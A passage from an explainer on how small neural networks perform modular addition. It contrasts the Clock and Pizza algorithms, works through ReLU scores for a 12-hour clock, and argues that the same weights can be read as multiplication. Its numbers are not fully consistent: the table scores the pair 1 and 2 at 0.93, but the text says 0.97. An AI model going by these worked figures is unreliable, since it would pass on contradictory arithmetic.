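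cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

sin(a + b) = sin a · cos b + cos a · sin b = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87

The result, (0.5, 0.87), is at 60°, the position of 2.

The same year, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues showed that some networks learn a different algorithm for the same task. They called the first algorithm the Clock and the new one the Pizza. The Pizza finds the midpoint between the two positions instead of adding the angles, and the direction of the midpoint gives the answer. For 9 and 5 the midpoint is (−0.43, −0.25), which points towards 7. The midpoint for 8 and 6 also points towards 7, while those for 1 and 1 and for 12 and 2 point towards 1. All these pairs add up to 2, and their midpoints lie on one line through the centre, with a different line for each possible answer.

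A simplified version needs two ReLU units for each line, one for each side of the centre. With the midpoint at (x, y), the units for the answer 2 are:

unit facing 1 = ReLU(0.87·x + 0.5·y)

unit facing 7 = ReLU(−0.87·x − 0.5·y)

| Numbers | Correct answer | Unit facing 1 | Unit facing 7 | Score for the answer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 12 and 2 | 2 | 0.87 | 0 | 0.87 |
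| 8 and 6 | 2 | 0 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 9 and 5 | 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 and 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 0.93 | 0 | 0.93 |

The network chooses the answer with the highest score. For 1 and 2 that is 3, which scores 0.97. The method fails for 10 and 4 because they are on opposite sides of the clock, so their midpoint is the centre. Trained networks avoid this by using several circles, each with a different step between consecutive numbers, since two numbers that are opposite on one circle needn't be opposite on another.

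Someone who looked at what most activates the unit facing 1 would label it "both numbers are close to 1", while someone who looked at its effect would label it "say 2". The labels seem unrelated, and the first doesn't show that the unit has a partner for numbers close to 7. Both labels make sense once we know the algorithm, because the unit does half of a test for whether the midpoint lies on a certain line.

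In the Pizza, the score for the correct answer falls as the two numbers get farther apart, from 1.00 for 1 and 1 to 0.50 for 9 and 5, whereas in the Clock it doesn't depend on the distance. Zhong and colleagues used this difference to test which algorithm each network had learned. Networks with ordinary attention tended to learn the Clock, while those with attention fixed to weight both numbers equally tended to learn the Pizza. So a unit's role can depend on design choices that have nothing to do with arithmetic. Some networks ran several imperfect algorithms in parallel.

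### When the same weights add or multiply

Even the statement that these networks add depends on what their inputs and outputs stand for. Suppose we keep every weight of the 12-hour network but relabel each number k as the remainder of 2^k after division by 13. The inputs for 9 and 5 now stand for 5 and 6, and the output for 2 now stands for 4. The calculation that gave 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour clock now gives 4 as the remainder of 5 × 6 after division by 13, which is correct. This works for every pair of inputs, so with the new labels the network multiplies.

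A slide rule works on the same principle. It only adds lengths, but this multiplies numbers because the numbers are spaced along its scales by their logarithms.

Describing a network as carrying out an algorithm for addition assumes that at least its inputs and outputs have content, because such an algorithm is supposed to explain why the answer is right. A description that avoids content by giving only what the two readings share, a way of combining 12 items in a cycle, doesn't explain this. Like the bare list of weights, it only predicts which output unit will be most active.

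Describing units by what they do doesn't assume that every hidden unit has a content of its own. In the Clock, a direction that carries cos(a + b) represents something about the sum, given that the inputs stand for numbers. In the Pizza, the unit facing 1 has a definite function, but it is often off when the sum is 2 and often on when the sum is something else. Only the pair of units, compared with the pairs for the other answers, indicates that the sum is 2.
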